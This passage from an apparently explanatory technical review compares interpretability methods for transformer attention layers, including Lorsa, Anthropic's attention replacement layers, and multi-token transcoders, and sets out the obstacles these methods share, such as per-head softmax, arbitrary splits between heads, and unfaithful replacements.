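| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

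Sharing query and key weights between heads limits the number of parameters in the layer. In Pythia, queries and keys have 64 dimensions, so a head with its own query and key weights would need 64 times as many parameters for them as for its value and output weights.

One could also describe Pythia's Lorsa layer as 96 fairly ordinary heads, each with 64 value dimensions that switch on and off separately. He et al. accept the resemblance but still count each dimension as a head, because heads in the same group often have related but distinct functions, and some groups have no obvious common theme.

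### What the narrow heads do

He and colleagues first looked for types of head that other researchers had described. They deleted Lorsa heads one at a time and measured the effect on the model's predictions, letting the change pass through MLP layers but not through other attention heads. In Pythia they found induction heads, name movers, successor heads that continue a sequence of numbers, and copy suppression heads that make the model less likely to repeat a name. They also found attention sinks, which attend to the start of the text.

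The Lorsa versions are usually narrower than the originals. One performs induction only for surnames and another only for the fragment "ve". Others respond to a previous "can" or "could", or to years of birth and death. Some may be too narrow. Three heads in layer 6 share the description "abbreviations in parentheses". They could respond to different kinds of abbreviation that the short labels don't distinguish, or Lorsa could have split one unit into three.

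In Llama-3.1-8B, six Lorsa heads bring the two numbers of "36+62=" to the final token:

| Number | What the three heads respond to |
|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43; last digit 4, 5 or 6; last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 55 to 99; 38 to 63; last digit 2 |

No single head identifies either number, but each set of three does. The second and third heads for 36 overlap only on numbers that end in 6, and 36 is the only such number from 27 to 43. The heads for 62 narrow the number to the range from 55 to 63, where only 62 ends in 2. These heads only fetch the numbers, so later parts of the model still have to add them.

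The heads' roles are less regular outside addition. The head that responds in addition problems when the second number ends in 2 responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12. Other heads are active for multiples of 7 and 11 in multiplication and division but have no clear role in addition. A description based on addition alone would therefore be wrong for the other operations.

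Llama also has heads in which all the later tokens in a sentence attend to a topic word. One responds to words about the presidency, and others to alcohol addiction or terms of service. He et al. hypothesize that these heads keep the topic available so that later predictions stay on it.

To compare interpretability with SAEs, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each Lorsa head or SAE feature from the eight contexts where it was most active, then use that description to predict activations in four other strongly active contexts and four random ones. They ran a second version of the test on the source tokens that contributed to an activation. Each comparison used 100 heads or features per layer of Pythia. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, so the two methods are roughly equal. At the 5% significance level they used, about one comparison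 would be significant by chance. Matching SAEs is a modest standard, since Shi and colleagues report that barely trained SAEs also do well on common evaluations.

### One unit from two original heads

The clearest example of a shared computation is a Pythia unit that performs induction for "you". It attends to an earlier "you" that followed the same word as the current token, such as "thank" or "with", and raises the logit of "you". About half of its output comes from the original head 5.0 and half from head 5.7. Both are induction heads, though head 5.0 had more than six times the effect of head 5.7 in a general test of induction.

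Lorsa has an advantage over methods that explain each head separately because it gives one attention pattern for the whole unit, along with the features that produce it.

To find out how common such units are, He and colleagues wrote the output of each Lorsa head as a combination of the original heads' outputs, averaged over more than a million tokens. They counted how many original heads it took to account for more than 90% of that output. If the shares were 48%, 45% and 7%, for example, the Lorsa head would count as spread over two original heads.

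About half of Pythia's units needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. The main text of the paper gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25% rather than half, with no explanation for the difference. The 25% figure would fit a definition that counts only units spread over three or more heads.

Both figures depend heavily on the threshold. A unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as spread over two, although most people would probably assign it to the first. The measure also compares only outputs, so it doesn't test whether the original heads attended to the same tokens as the Lorsa head. The results are reasonable evidence that computation spread across heads is common in Pythia, but the exact share is uncertain.

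The number of Lorsa heads is even weaker evidence for attention head superposition in the strict sense. A Lorsa layer has 6,000 heads because the researchers chose that number. Each Lorsa head can write in only one direction, so an original head that copies thousands of different words has to be split into many Lorsa heads, even if copying is its only function.

### Does Lorsa separate the toy examples?

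Lorsa could separate the two skip-trigrams [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5], which ordinary heads can handle jointly by adding and cancelling their outputs. One Lorsa head can attend from 1 to 0 and raise the logit of 4, and another can attend from 2 to 0 and raise the logit of 5. If the text contains no 0, these heads attend to tokens that add nothing to their output.

The simplest solution puts these heads in different groups, since they need different attention patterns. But they could also share a group that attends equally to 0 and to the current token. The head for 4 would read +1 from token 0, −1 from token 2 and nothing from token 1. If the text contains 0 and ends in 1, its activation is 0.5. If the text contains 0 and ends in 2, the two readings cancel. If it ends in 2 and contains no 0, the activation is negative, so Lorsa sets it to zero. The head for 5 would do the reverse.

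Each head would then have one skip-trigram, but we couldn't tell which one from the attention pattern they share. We would have to look at what each token contributes to the activation, $A^g_{ij} v^h_j$, which He and colleagues call the z pattern. They acknowledge that sharing raises doubts about whether we can understand the heads independently, but say their results with z patterns have been positive so far.

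Finding a pair of tokens by elimination is harder. Suppose a group attends equally to the two signal tokens, and three of its heads read the following invented values:

| Head | Reads from 3 | Reads from 4 | Activation on 3 and 3 | Activation on 3 and 4 | Activation on 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed pair | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Double 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

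If the layer keeps only one head at a time, it keeps the mixed-pair head when the text contains 3 and 4, and one of the others when both tokens are the same. So Lorsa can give the pair its own head. But that head's activation is 1.1 in all three cases, so it is specific to the pair only because of the competition between heads, not because of its own weights. With 64 active heads, as in Pythia, the mixed-pair head could write on all three inputs, and the model would again have to identify the pair from the sum of several heads.

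### Queries and keys stay large and shared

Ideally, a Lorsa head would have one-dimensional query and key weights as well. He et al. tried reducing these dimensions while keeping the total parameter count constant. Performance fell sharply when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when there were fewer groups of Lorsa heads sharing query and key weights than there were original heads. Between these limits, the amount of sharing made little difference to the error.

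They offer two explanations for the first result. The method may have a weakness, which they hope to overcome, or attention units may need several query-key dimensions, since an induction unit has to match many possible previous tokens. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble with single query and key directions, and the "Aunt Mary Sue" example in Claude 3.5 Haiku also needs more than one pair of directions. The second explanation is therefore plausible, and if it is correct, a single direction for each part of the head would be the wrong target.

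Since each group closely resembles an original head, Lorsa might also just be copying the original QK circuits. He and colleagues tested this with three versions:

| Query and key weights | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random at first, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and fixed | 12.4% |

They conclude that Lorsa learns something that the original QK circuits don't contain. The differences support this but are small. With fixed weights, each unit has to use the attention pattern of a single original head, yet the error is only about a tenth higher. Most of Lorsa's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on finding new attention patterns.

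### Errors and inactive heads

The unexplained 11% is a substantial gap, and Lorsa generally had larger errors than SAEs trained on the same layers. Some of this difference is expected because Lorsa has the harder task. The two methods tend to make large errors on the same tokens, and their errors point in related directions. He and colleagues suggest that both miss something that is hard to represent with sparse dictionaries, such as very rare features, or parts of the activation that are dense or nonlinear.

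Most of the Lorsa heads were also inactive, despite a search for better training settings, so each layer had fewer working units than its nominal 6,000 heads. In follow-up work by the same team, Wang, Ge and colleagues assigned a separate set of Lorsa heads to each head in the original layer. They started each set with its original head's query and key weights, and with value and output directions from the subspaces that head uses. In a layer with 32,768 Lorsa heads, this sharply reduced the number of inactive heads and improved the reconstruction.

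Starting training from the original heads is useful, but it may make Lorsa more likely to find units that each belong to one of those heads. The count of shared units is worth repeating with and without this starting point.

He et al. list two further limits. Lorsa reproduces one layer at a time, so it can't represent a unit that the model spreads over several layers. They think a cross-layer version might be feasible. They also looked for Lorsa heads that work together across layers, for example where one head prepares the queries or keys of another, but their early attempts failed.

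Some critics object to replacement layers in general, because a layer can predict the right output by a different method from the original.

### What Anthropic tried

Anthropic's interpretability team worked on the same problem and published *Progress on Attention* in April 2025, the month in which Lorsa appeared. Jermyn and colleagues had begun with a wide layer of ordinary heads, trained to imitate the original. Instead of fixing each head's dimensions in advance, they used a penalty to keep the heads simple:

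$$\big[\,\|W_{QK}\|_* \, \|W_{OV}\|_*\,\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

Here $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is small if the matrix uses few directions. To see why the exponent matters, suppose each direction has strength 1 and $\beta$ is 0.75. A head that contains two independent skip-trigrams uses two directions in each circuit, so its penalty is $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} = 2.83$. Two separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 2 in total, so the penalty encourages training to put the skip-trigrams in separate heads.

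An induction head should stay whole because it has to combine any match with any information. With two directions in each circuit, a single head has a penalty of 2.83, while separate one-dimensional heads for the four combinations would have a total penalty of 4, so training favours the single head.

Unlike Lorsa, this approach lets a unit have as many dimensions as it needs. The team found some heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They suspected that they had not optimised the training well. Training large numbers of heads efficiently was difficult, and the team had many possible loss functions but no clear measure for choosing between them. They still thought the approach could probably work.

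They then tried a simpler design called a multi-token transcoder. It borrows the original attention patterns instead of learning its own. An encoder computes the activation $a_k(j)$ of each feature $k$ at each source token. The feature then moves to the destination along its own mixture of the original heads' patterns, where a decoder writes it in the direction $d_k$:

$$\hat o_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \ell_{kh}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_k(j)$$

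The learned weights $\ell_{kh}$ determine how much of each head's pattern the feature uses. If a feature gives two heads a weight of 0.5 each, and the heads put 0.8 and 0.6 of their attention on a token, the feature's combined attention to that token is 0.7. The weights can be negative. The team also added a pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so that a feature can imitate an MLP.

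Many of the resulting features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another followed negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its output changed sign at the reversal. Features with similar mixtures of heads formed meaningful clusters, including one for induction in code and another that seemed to track the token's place in a sentence. The team often saw features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, but didn't know what they were for.

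In the Anthropic comparison, which held the error constant, restricting each feature to a single head required two to four times as many active features. In the Lorsa comparison, which held the number of active heads constant, fixing the query and key weights increased the error only slightly. These results seem to conflict, but both could be right if adding more active features reduces the error only slowly.

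### Is one direction the right size?

Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether what information moves is coupled to where it moves. In one comparison, they took ordinary SAE features and moved each through whichever head carried it most in that context. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner than these. In another, they trained the encoder only as an SAE, then learned how to move its features through single heads. These features were much harder to interpret, and at most sparsity levels they reconstructed the output no better, or substantially worse. They concluded that the two parts are probably coupled and that methods should learn them together, as Lorsa does.

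Their results are less favourable to Lorsa's one-dimensional outputs. A skip-trigram has to move only one direction, while induction has to move many, so the team expected many small clusters of features and a few large ones. Instead, cluster sizes followed a smooth power law with no natural division. They found a similar distribution when they repeated the analysis with SAEs trained on value vectors from two layers.

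Attention units may therefore vary widely in size. If so, Lorsa describes the smallest ones well but splits the larger ones into pieces. Researchers would have to reassemble these pieces, and the shared query and key weights don't reliably show which pieces belong to the same unit.

Multi-token transcoders have the opposite limitation. They let a feature combine several heads, but they take the attention patterns as given. The team considered returning to replacement layers that combine these transcoders with separate features for queries and keys.

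### Replacing the whole model

He and colleagues also tried replacing all the layers of a two-layer transformer, using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs. By tracing effects through these units and testing which pairs of features produced the attention scores, they recovered a clear graph of an induction circuit. They found nothing more interesting, which they attribute to the small model's limited abilities.

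The abstract of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, revised for ICLR 2026, also reports "subtoken induction heads", which work with characters instead of whole tokens. These may be related to Anthropic's induction features for syllables in words that start with C or K.

OpenMOSS has since moved to larger models. It announced complete replacement models on 12 February 2026, according to the project page for *Llamascopium*, its training software. Like the two-layer version, these combine Lorsa with transcoders so that every layer consists of sparse units.

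*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool that generates graphs from such a replacement of Qwen3-1.7B. The tool uses about 16,000 Lorsa heads for each attention layer, with 64 active at a time. Neuronpedia lists one of these layers as *15-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*.

Neuronpedia shows the query-key pairs behind a Lorsa unit's attention, the single features that contributed most to that attention, and the source tokens that contributed to the unit's activation. For example, on a prompt that requires the model to infer Austin from Dallas, a user can examine what information a unit moved and why it attended where it did.

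It's harder to judge how much of the model's own computation such a graph captures, and a graph can be easy to read even if it leaves out much of that computation. A complete replacement model approximates every attention layer and every MLP layer, so errors can accumulate, as they can in the graphs that Kamath and colleagues built with multi-token transcoders.

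## Which obstacles do these methods share?

Bushnaq and colleagues write that it has been difficult to find satisfactory activation-based methods for computations that several heads share. The attempts they cite are a post on dictionaries of attention outputs, the gated attention block, bilinear dictionary learning, Anthropic's *Progress on Attention* and the QK attributions for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they leave out Lorsa. They have a stake in this judgment, since their paper proposes a rival method that splits the weights. But one of them, Lee Sharkey, also co-wrote the notes on gated attention blocks and bilinear dictionary learning, so part of the criticism comes from someone who tried the approach.

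The paper gives few reasons specific to attention. Four obstacles help explain the difficulty, and most of them follow from the formulas for an attention layer.

### Every head has its own softmax

An attention score is a sum over pairs of features, so one might describe a shared unit as a pair that adds the same amount to the score in several heads. But the same amount can have very different effects. With two source positions, the first gets the weight

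$$A_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

Suppose a pair of features adds 2 to $s_1$ in two heads. In one head, the two positions had equal scores before the addition, so attention to the first position rises from 0.50 to 0.88. In the other head, the second position's score was 4 higher, so attention to the first rises only from 0.02 to 0.12. If the two OV circuits are equally strong, the pair affects the output almost four times as much through one head as through the other, because of scores that have nothing to do with the unit.

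It is also unclear how to divide the attention among the pairs within one head. Suppose two pairs each add 2 to the attention score of a position that trails another by 4. Either pair alone raises the position's attention from 0.02 to 0.12, and both together raise it to 0.50. Whichever pair we add first gets credit for 0.10, and the other for 0.38.

Bushnaq and colleagues face the same problem when they compare interactions across heads. They subtract each head's average interaction strength and divide by its standard deviation. This puts the heads on one scale but hides real differences in their interaction strengths. For example, doubling a head's query weights doubles all its interaction strengths and sharpens its attention pattern, but the standardised values stay the same.

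A better solution is to measure effects in odds. Adding 2 to a position's score multiplies the odds of attending there rather than elsewhere by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in every head, whatever the other scores are. This makes pairs comparable across heads, but the layer's output still depends on the attention weights, not the odds.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token. Their method, which ACC++ later extended, replaces the softmax with a linear measure that compares a token's attention score with the average score of the other tokens, so contributions to it add up. If we take the difference between the two, it is positive for any token that gets more than an equal share of the attention, but it can also be positive for a token that gets less. With scores of 3,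 2 and −5, the second token is 3 points above the average of the other two but gets only 27% of the attention.

A replacement layer can avoid the comparison by giving the whole unit one attention pattern, but this is only an approximation if the original heads differ. Suppose a feature of strength $f$ adds $2f$ to one position's lead in attention score in two heads, and that position starts level in the first head and 4 behind in the second. For strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average attention to that position is 0.26, 0.50, 0.74 and 0.94. A single head that used only this feature would raise the log odds by the same amount at each step, but the log odds of the average rise by 1.05, 1.05 and 1.69, so no such head can match the average exactly.

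### Many splits give the same behaviour

If two heads have the same attention pattern, their combined output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W^1_{OV}\, x_j + \sum_j A_{ij}\, W^2_{OV}\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \big(W^1_{OV} + W^2_{OV}\big)\, x_j$$

Only the sum of the two OV matrices affects the model's behaviour. We can therefore add a matrix to one and subtract it from the other without changing that behaviour, as long as the rank of each resulting matrix doesn't exceed its head's dimension.

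For example, suppose two heads attend to the same noun and move its grammatical number, represented by the value 1, and its topic, represented by 0.5. In one version, each head moves one of these values. In another, head 1 reads their sum and writes half of it to each slot, while head 2 reads their difference, adds half of it to the number slot and subtracts half from the topic slot. Both versions put 1 in the number slot and 0.5 in the topic slot.

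| Version | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Mixed | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (1, 0.5) |

The two versions have the same total for any noun, but the scores for single heads would differ. In the separate version, deleting head 1 removes grammatical number and leaves the topic intact. Deleting either head in the mixed version damages both number and topic.

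The split that training produces may be arbitrary. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, doesn't determine the split, because we can rotate the two heads' value and output weights together without changing their total size. For two heads that make full use of 128-entry value vectors, the split can vary in $2 \times 128^2 = 32{,}768$ independent directions.

The argument is exact only for identical patterns. Suppose the patterns are $\bar A + D$ and $\bar A - D$, where $\bar A$ is their average. The combined output is then

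$$\sum_j \bar A_{ij}\, \big(W^1_{OV} + W^2_{OV}\big)\, x_j + \sum_j D_{ij}\, \big(W^1_{OV} - W^2_{OV}\big)\, x_j$$

so the split matters only to the extent that the patterns differ. If the heads put 0.51 and 0.49 of their attention on a token, the sum of the matrices has a weight of 0.50 there and their difference has a weight of 0.01. A method with an error of a few percent could easily miss the second term.

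Researchers can get around this obstacle by finding texts on which the heads' attention patterns differ. The two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small look redundant on long matches, but only one of them attends strongly when the match is a single token. On such texts, it matters which head moves what information.

Alternatively, researchers who only want to know what the layer does can ignore how the computation is split between heads, because they need only the sum of the heads' outputs. A dictionary of the layer's output and a Lorsa layer both work this way. The ambiguity returns when researchers assign the result to heads. For example, if two heads have the same attention pattern, a feature in a multi-token transcoder could weight them 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1, and its output would be the same.

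### Where to attend and what to move

An attention unit combines a rule for where to attend with a rule for what to move, and most of these methods study one while taking the other as given. Jermyn and colleagues observe that, of the approaches they tried before QK diagonalization, only the wide replacement layer could explain how attention patterns form "even in principle". Dictionaries of the layer's output show even less than multi-token transcoders do, because their features appear only at the destination, not the source. Adding these dictionaries to attribution graphs helped the team less than expected, since many of the new features were easy to guess from the old graphs. The bilinear dictionaries and the contrastive method of Lee and colleagues instead analyse attention scores and leave out the OV circuits.

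Jermyn and colleagues think the two parts are probably coupled, which would make studying them separately a problem, but they acknowledge that part of their evidence is weak. When they compared multi-token transcoders with ordinary SAE features, the transcoder did better if each SAE feature was limited to one fixed head, but the SAE did better if that head was chosen afresh in each context. They hadn't yet tried moving SAE features through all the heads.

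If the parts are coupled, a method has to search for both together, and the number of candidates grows quickly. Each bilinear dictionary has 2,400 features, which gives 5.76 million pairs of a query feature and a key feature, and as many pairs of a feature to read and a feature to write. Describing a whole unit takes one pair of each kind, so there are about 33 trillion combinations. A layer of 12 heads also has 4,095 groups of heads that could carry out the unit. Luger and colleagues' tool uses a dictionary of 10 million features, which would give $10^{28}$ combinations before counting groups of heads.

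Nobody has to check every combination of features. If 20 features are active at each of two positions, there are only 160,000 combinations to consider. A single head is easier still, because it is completely described by one table for its QK circuit and one for its OV circuit, with about 11.5 million entries in total.

This shortcut doesn't work for a group of heads, even if we ignore the softmax. Suppose a text matches head 1's QK circuit with strength 2 and head 2's with strength 1, and their OV circuits write 1 and 3 respectively. Together the heads contribute $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 5$. If we first added up their QK tables and their OV tables, we would get $(2 + 1) \times (1 + 3) = 12$. For a group, we need a table that links each query-key pair to what the heads move when that pair is present.

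Gated attention blocks, Lorsa and Anthropic's wide replacement layer avoid listing combinations by learning both parts through training. This makes the search possible, but it is still difficult. Anthropic couldn't get its layer to train well, and in Lorsa the rule for where to attend is still shared by a group of heads.

### The same outputs from a different computation

A replacement layer can match the original's outputs but compute them differently. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this risk comes from the replacement's functional form. Replacement layers are much wider than the originals and often use different nonlinear units, so they can perform computations that the originals couldn't. To choose the right replacement, researchers would already have to know roughly what kind of computation they are looking for.

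*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, demonstrates the problem. It distinguishes SAEs, which model what activations contain, from transcoders, which model how the network computes them. A poor SAE dictionary may therefore be unhelpful without being misleading about the computation, but a transcoder can be wrong about the mechanism even if its features are easy to interpret and its error is low.

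The layer in his example takes the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds these neurons almost exactly. Olah then sets 5% of the training examples to the same example $p$, in which the first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. The transcoder learns an additional feature that detects $p$ and outputs all of it, $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$. The original layer has no such mechanism, since it processes each input separately.

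The transcoder's training rewards sparsity, so it favours the memorised explanation of $p$, which needs one active feature, over the correct one, which needs three. Olah finds that such memorising features appear when the frequency of the repeated example multiplied by the strength of the sparsity reward is high enough.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature has a strength of $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$ and reproduces the right output. But if we raise the second input from 1 to 1.1, the feature raises all three outputs by 0.1, whereas in the original layer only the second output would change.

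This suggests a remedy. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{original}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Training can estimate this with little compute by comparing the two layers' responses to changes in random directions. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, but the ordinary features for the same three inputs stayed slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend an exact match for real networks. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian contains one large effect and nine small ones, and the small ones aren't part of the mechanism.

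His experiment does not include attention. The Jacobian of an attention layer would also capture how a small change at one position shifts the attention pattern, so matching it could test the query-key part of a replacement. But like attribution patching, this test would reveal little where a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token.

The best defence of replacement layers is that they imitate one layer at a time, which limits how much their computation can differ from the original. Two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps, but they can differ much less if their memory has to match after every step. Olah makes this argument, but also presents the absolute-value example as proof that some difference is still possible.

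The defence is weaker for a replacement that covers several layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders whose features can write to many later layers, using a toy model of logical operations where the true circuit is known. These transcoders can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that produces the same behaviour. A cross-layer version of Lorsa would be a natural way to capture units spread over several layers, but its training might also favour unfaithful circuits of this kind.

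Lorsa is closer to the original layer than an MLP transcoder is, because its parts are attention heads with a softmax. But it has many more attention patterns than the original layer, and only a limited number of its heads can be active at once, so one head can displace another.

Working with the weights doesn't automatically prevent this either. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that has a separate set of weights for every training example, plus one leftover part that makes the total equal the original weights. It reproduces every output, but it is only a lookup table. The additional requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination rules it out.

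### Feature splitting

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Suppose a layer writes (1, 0.1) when the subject is "dogs" and (1, −0.1) when it is "committees". One feature for plural subjects, pointing along (1, 0), leaves an error of 0.1 in both cases. Two features, one for each word, leave no error, and only one of them is active at a time. Because the split improves accuracy without reducing sparsity, a dictionary with spare capacity will tend to split the feature. The same reasoning applies to every other plural noun, so the dictionary tends to end up with many features for individual nouns instead of one for all plural subjects.

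The number of features then depends more on the size of the dictionary than on the model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the MLP layers of their small language model. The number of live features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and a geometric comparison indicated that the extra ones were pieces of existing features. Their own method used about the same number of parts regardless of how many it was allowed. The experiment doesn't show how much splitting occurs in Lorsa or in dictionaries of attention outputs, but both reward sparsity in ways similar to transcoders.

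Researchers disagree about how serious splitting is. Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as a sign that the replacement has learned a different internal structure. Olah separates faithfulness from simplicity. If many separate features accurately approximate one multidimensional feature, he counts this as a failure of simplicity, which makes the model harder to understand but doesn't make the account false. Both can be right about different cases. Separate features for "dogs" and "committees" are harmless if they predict what the model does with "wolves", but otherwise the decomposition has missed the rule.

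### No known answer to check against

Researchers can compare a decomposition of a toy model with the units they built into it, but they have no list of built-in units for a real language model. Bushnaq and colleagues note in passing that one would first have to accept that such a network has true mechanisms at all.

On Luger and colleagues' maps, the queries, keys and outputs of the answer-selecting head form one continuous cloud, which could mean one broad role or many overlapping ones. Another model could check an exact description of the role against every example, but the team doesn't have one. For heads with several roles, they propose a stronger test, which involves splitting the head into one head per behaviour and showing that together these reproduce the original. That would be good evidence, but the new heads would themselves be a replacement that could produce the same outputs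 by a different computation.

Without a known correct decomposition to compare against, researchers usually tune their methods by reconstruction error and sparsity, but feature splitting improves both. Interventions are a better check because they test predictions that the methods weren't trained to fit, but each intervention covers only a few prompts.

### Proved limits and practical difficulties

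The table shows where each method runs into the four obstacles. "Not attempted" means the method leaves out the part of attention where the obstacle arises.

| Method | Unequal effects of scores | Arbitrary split between heads | Where and what studied apart | Different computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and gates for whole heads | Not attempted | Yes | Not attempted | No |
| Dictionary of the layer's output | Not attempted | Partly | Yes | Partly |
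| Bilinear dictionaries | Yes | Not attempted | Yes | Partly |
| Contrastive covariances | Yes | Not attempted | Yes | No |
| Head loadings and QK attributions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Multi-token transcoders | Not attempted | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Gated block, wide replacement layer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lorsa | No | No | Partly | Yes |

Some of these limits are certain. A method that takes the attention pattern as an input can't explain how the pattern formed. If two heads always have the same pattern, no experiment on the layer's total output can determine how the computation is divided between them. Olah's example proves that low error and high sparsity don't guarantee the right mechanism. These limits don't prove that activation-based methods must fail, and the methods that learn whole units already avoid the first two.

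The size of the joint search, the difficulty of training wide layers and the shortage of good measures are practical problems that better engineering might overcome. It is sometimes unclear whether a limit is practical. For example, QK diagonalization matched the original attention patterns poorly. Jermyn and colleagues suspect this is because it uses one direction per side, but they haven't ruled out a problem with training.

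By contrast, the method of Kamath and colleagues just lacks a tool to find inhibitory feature pairs automatically, and nothing in the mathematics prevents building one.

Some of the four obstacles also affect methods that split the weights instead of the activations. Such a method still has to deal with a separate softmax in every head. Bushnaq and colleagues also split the query, key, value and output matrices separately, so someone has to work out afterwards which parts belong together. Their automatic method groups only parts that matter at the same position, so it can miss an induction unit, whose query and key parts may never matter at the same position.
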